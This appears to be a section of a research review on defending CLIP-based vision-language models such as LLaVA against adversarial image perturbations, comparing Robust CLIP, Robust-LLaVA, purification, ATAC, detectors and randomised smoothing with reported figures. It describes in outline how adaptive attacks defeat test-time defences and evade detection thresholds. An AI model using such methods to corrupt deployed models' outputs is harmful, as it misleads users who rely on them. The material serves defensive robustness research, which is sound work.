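The first such method for CLIP, TeCoA, uses labelled ImageNet pictures. It trains the encoder to match an attacked picture of a dog to the text for "dog" and not to the texts for the other ImageNet classes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) identifies two problems with this. The training leaves out texts outside the ImageNet classes, so their match with images can deteriorate. It also uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on a vector's length, while LLaVA's connector is set up for vectors of the usual length.

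Their own method, FARE, doesn't use text. With $\phi_{\text{org}}$ as the original encoder and $\phi$ as the copy in training, it minimises

$$L(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

summed over the training images. The inner step looks for the altered image $z$ whose vector lies furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean image. This is nearly the same as the plain distance attack that Zini and colleagues ran. The outer step then changes the encoder to bring that vector back.

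The method needs no labels because the original encoder's vector is the target for every image. It also limits the damage to clean images, because the maximum includes the case $z = x$. The new encoder's vector for a clean image is therefore at most $\sqrt{L}$ from the original one. The vector for the attacked version is within the same distance, so the two are at most $2\sqrt{L}$ apart. If training makes $L$ small, a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the connector or the language model.

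The fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, with 10 PGD steps per image, and used about 0.2% of the compute for training CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B under attacks with full access to the defended model.

| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO, attacked at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 |
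|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| Robust CLIP, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| Robust CLIP, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

At the same training budget, Robust CLIP was about as robust as TeCoA and considerably better on clean images. None of 150 targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded against it, while all 150 succeeded against the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that such attacks on users are no longer possible. The untargeted attack at 4/255 still reduced the caption score by 60%, so their conclusion doesn't extend to an attacker who only wants the description to be wrong.

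### Retraining the language side

In Robust CLIP, the connector and language model were trained on the original encoder's output, so they receive features that the fine-tuning has changed. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead built the model around a robust encoder from the start. They took encoders that other researchers had already trained on attacked images, using billions of web images and then ImageNet. They trained a new connector on image-text pairs, then trained the connector and language model together on LLaVA's usual instructions, so that both could learn to use the robust encoder's features.

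With the larger of their two encoders, which has a billion parameters, the caption score fell from 110.4 to 76.6 under a white-box attack at 4/255. With Robust CLIP, it fell from 117.3 to 35.1 in the same tests.

Li, Yang and colleagues attribute Robust-LLaVA's strength to training the connector together with the robust encoder. But Robust-LLaVA's encoder is about three times the size of Robust CLIP's and was trained on far more attacked images, and these differences probably matter more than the joint training. When Malik and colleagues trained the language side in the same way around a small encoder made robust using ImageNet alone, the caption score on unattacked images was only 77.3. Malik, Naseer and Khan also attributed most of the gain to the encoder in their later experiment.

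Defences reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on VQAv2 was 75.7% with the original CLIP encoder and 68.0% with Robust-LLaVA. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, it was 44.1% with the original encoder, 33.4% with Robust CLIP and 24.3% with Robust-LLaVA. A defended model may therefore still describe street scenes fairly well but read receipts poorly.

The defended models are also more sensitive to fog and loss of contrast. As simulated fog thickened from the mildest to the most severe level, the caption score fell by 14% with the original encoder, 57% with Robust-LLaVA and 84% with Robust CLIP. Loss of contrast lowered both defended models' scores by over 90%, compared with 31% for the original. However, the defended models coped better with JPEG compression.

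Adding the original encoder alongside the robust one improves clean performance but loses most of the robustness. Malik and colleagues built a model that used both, and its clean caption score rose to 125.9, almost the undefended level. Under attack at 4/255 it scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. The attacker only has to corrupt the weaker encoder's tokens, because the language model receives them too.

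### When the defence pays for itself

Li, Yang and colleagues tested both defended models on images from MABA, their attack that uses an undefended CLIP encoder as its surrogate. They compared the results with those of LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | GPTScore, clean | GPTScore, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 81.47% | 60.22% | 81.97 | 43.02 |
| Robust CLIP | 68.25% | 65.15% | 68.52 | 62.62 |
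| Robust-LLaVA | 65.56% | 64.61% | 68.59 | 66.86 |

The defended models lost very little under attack, but they started much lower. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many images are attacked. Let $C$ be the points a defence loses on clean images and $G$ the points it gains on attacked ones, both relative to the undefended model. If a share $p$ of the images is attacked, the defence raises the average score when $pG > (1-p)C$, or

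$$p > \frac{C}{C + G}.$$

For Robust CLIP on questions, $C = 81.47 - 68.25 = 13.22$ and $G = 65.15 - 60.22 = 4.93$, so the break-even share is 0.73. On captions, $C = 13.45$ and $G = 19.60$, so the share is 0.41. For Robust-LLaVA, the shares are 0.78 on questions and 0.36 on captions. Robust-LLaVA's smaller loss on questions is misleading, since it was less accurate than Robust CLIP even on the attacked images.

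These thresholds weight every error equally, but an attacker may choose the images on which an error does the most harm, such as road signs or medical scans. If a wrong answer on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as one on a clean image, the break-even share for Robust CLIP on questions falls from 0.73 to 0.21.

### The undefended model was a different model

About 6 of the 13 points that Robust CLIP lost on clean questions come from the defence, and the other 7 or so come from the difference between two models. LLaVA-OneVision uses a SigLIP encoder and the language model Qwen2. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an older model with CLIP ViT-L/14 and the language model Vicuna. They report 68.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with the 4/255 encoder, almost exactly the 68.25% in MABA's test. With its original encoder, LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.5%, about 6 points higher.

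A fair comparison would run MABA on undefended LLaVA-1.5. If that model lost the same 21.25 points as LLaVA-OneVision, the break-even share on questions would be 0.34 instead of 0.73. LLaVA-1.5 would probably lose more, because its encoder is a version of MABA's surrogate, and that would lower the share further.

The white-box results for LLaVA-1.5 allow the same calculation with a single base model. Against attacks at 4/255, the 4/255 version of Robust CLIP breaks even when 17% of the questions or 26% of the captioning images are attacked. For the 2/255 version, which loses less performance on clean images, the shares are 11% and 17%. A stronger attack makes the defence more worthwhile, even though the defended model does much worse, because the undefended model fails completely.

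Even 11% would be an extraordinarily high rate of attack for a general-purpose assistant. Few such services would gain average accuracy from either defence, so the defences are worth using mainly where an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary one.

### Surviving a transferred attack

MABA's perturbations exploit the directions in which the original CLIP encoder is most sensitive, and adversarial training changes these directions. As with BLIP-2, if a model withstands these perturbations, that doesn't show how robust it would be to an attack computed on the model itself.

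Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on LLaVA with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of MABA's.

| Test | Clean | Attack computed on undefended LLaVA | Attack computed on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CLIP, COCO captions | 117.3 | 117.4 | 35.4 |
| Robust-LLaVA, COCO captions | 110.4 | 110.3 | 76.8 |
| Robust CLIP, VQAv2 | 66.6% | 66.5% | 28.9% |
| Robust-LLaVA, VQAv2 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 49.3% |

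The transferred attack had no measurable effect on either defence. At 8/255, the direct attack lowered Robust CLIP's caption score by 70%, to 18.0, and Robust-LLaVA's by 30%, to 47.1. Robust-LLaVA is clearly the stronger defence by this test, which one would not have expected from MABA's results on questions. Attackers could also run the direct attack, since both teams have published their models.

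The white-box figures may also overstate how robust the defences are, because a stronger attack could lower them further. Robust CLIP kept a caption score of 61.1 under a single attack at 4/255. The score fell to 35.1 when Malik and colleagues used a sequence of attacks with several reference captions, repeating the attack at higher numerical precision on images that had resisted.

### Cleaning the image

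Input purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the model processes the image. Simple versions compress or smooth the image. More complex ones add noise and then use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to reconstruct a clean image. CLIPure applies the same idea to CLIP's image vector instead of the pixels.

A cleaning step suited to one perturbation may do little against another, as Kim and colleagues found with JPEG compression. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, add that purification often lowers accuracy on clean images and remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the cleaning step can include it in the calculation and look for a perturbation that survives it. Randomising the cleaning step doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

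Su and Balogh measured the effect on a related defence, the test-time counterattack (TTC). TTC adds a second perturbation to the incoming image to move its vector as far as possible from where the attacker left it. On six image classification datasets, CLIP's accuracy with TTC was 16.5% under an ordinary attack and 1.3% under an adaptive one. Moving the vector away from the attacker's position also doesn't guarantee that it returns to the right one. On clean pictures of pets, TTC lowered CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 64.7%.

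### Correcting the vector

Su and Balogh's own defence, ATAC, corrects CLIP's image vector directly. It flips the image once and rotates it by four different angles, then computes the vector $f(x_i)$ of each version and its drift from the original,

$$d_i = f(x_i) - f(x).$$

Flips and rotations disturb an adversarial pattern more than they disturb the picture's content. For an attacked image, the drifts should therefore agree and point back towards the correct content, while for a clean image they should point in various directions. ATAC measures the agreement by the average cosine between each drift and their mean $\bar d$. If it exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the vector with $f(x) + 7\bar d$. (The published formula defines the drift with the opposite sign, which would push the vector further from the transformed versions.)

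Averaged over 13 datasets, ATAC's accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 80.9%, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier defence. It took about five times as long to run as plain CLIP and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.4 points, to 60.2%. However, this means ATAC was less accurate on clean images than on attacked ones. The gap was larger on Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken. ATAC's accuracy there was 16.5% on clean pictures and 65.6% on attacked ones.

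With the ATAC defence, CLIP can recognise attacked images better than clean ones, which no defence should make possible. Su and Balogh traced this effect to the attack. An ordinary untargeted attack pushes the image directly away from its correct label, so the direction of the push reveals that label. ATAC reverses the push and recovers a label that CLIP may not have given for the clean image. When they greatly increased the attacker's budget, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7%, because a larger push is easier to detect and reverse.

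An attacker can avoid revealing the label by not using it. When the attack only maximised the distance between the clean and attacked vectors, ATAC's accuracy on the same six datasets fell to 37.5%. VEAttack and many other attacks on vision-language models already work this way. On a partly different set of six datasets, an adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2% by triggering the correction and then maximising the final error. Su and Balogh point out that this attack takes longer to compute than the one on TTC, but at about 0.65 seconds per image, the extra time is hardly an obstacle.

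Newer test-time defences mostly lack this kind of test. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports 80.6% accuracy for its counterattack under 100 steps of PGD. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses four attacks, including the strong combination AutoAttack, but computes all of them on CLIP without the defence, a flaw that stronger attacks don't fix. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) defends computing attacks on undefended CLIP as realistic, since attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a company has added to it. That is reasonable for an attacker who spreads images widely without a particular victim in mind, but it is a weak basis for relying on a published defence against someone who has studied the system.

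These defences are also built for classification with CLIP's summary vector, so their results say little about captions, which depend on the patch tokens.

### Detecting an attack

A detector decides whether to trust an image without changing it. ATAC's threshold is a simple detector, since it treats an image as attacked when the drifts agree closely enough. With a threshold of 0.7 or lower, ATAC altered so many clean images that its accuracy on them collapsed, while a higher threshold let more attacked images through. Su and Balogh also designed an attack to keep the agreement below the threshold, and it lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 24.3%. This was less damaging than the attack that triggered the correction, because pushing an image away from its label tends to produce the agreement the attacker wants to avoid.

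Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that a detector could look for the shrunken singular values they found after every attack they examined. They haven't tested such a detector, and an attacker who knew of it could add a loss term that keeps those values normal.

Detection is harder when attacks are rare, even if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one image in a thousand is attacked, fewer than 2% of the flagged images are attacks. A system that refused every flagged image would mostly refuse ordinary users.

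### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If $p_A$ is the probability of the winning answer and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the answer can't change for any perturbation with Euclidean length below

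$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.

Free text complicates the vote, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to group the answers by meaning before counting them. They prove that the guarantee still holds when there are only two possible classes of answer and the second model is wrong less than half the time. The method suits a choice such as harmful or harmless better than it suits captions, where it may find no majority meaning and therefore give no guarantee.

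The usual method needs 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image. Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer can suffice, with little reduction in the guaranteed radius on average. The reduction is larger for images whose copies nearly all get the same label. For example, if all copies get the same label, with $\sigma$ = 0.25 and a required confidence of 99.9%, 10,000 copies guarantee a radius of 0.80 and 100 copies guarantee 0.37.

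Either radius is tiny compared with the attacks in the earlier sections, because those attacks limit the change to each pixel value and not the total length. A change of 8/255 to all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image has length

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2.$$

Even changing every pixel value by one brightness level has length 1.5, about twice the larger radius. To guarantee a radius of 12.2 with $p_A = 0.99$, the noise would need a standard deviation of about five times the brightness range, which would destroy the picture. Smoothing can still make an attack harder beyond the guaranteed radius, but that protection has to be tested like any other defence.

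The guarantee also covers only the image, and Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that defenders of multimodal models can't assume they know which input an attacker has altered. If the model consistently misreads the clean image, smoothing guarantees the same misreading.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the noise to the encoder alone and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the features of the clean and attacked images, again for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. This directly limits the change in features that attacks such as VEAttack try to cause. For a classifier that compares cosine similarities, that minimum can be turned into a guarantee about the label. In a model that generates text, the features still have to pass through the connector and the language model, and Jain and colleagues describe guarantees for that whole process as an open challenge.
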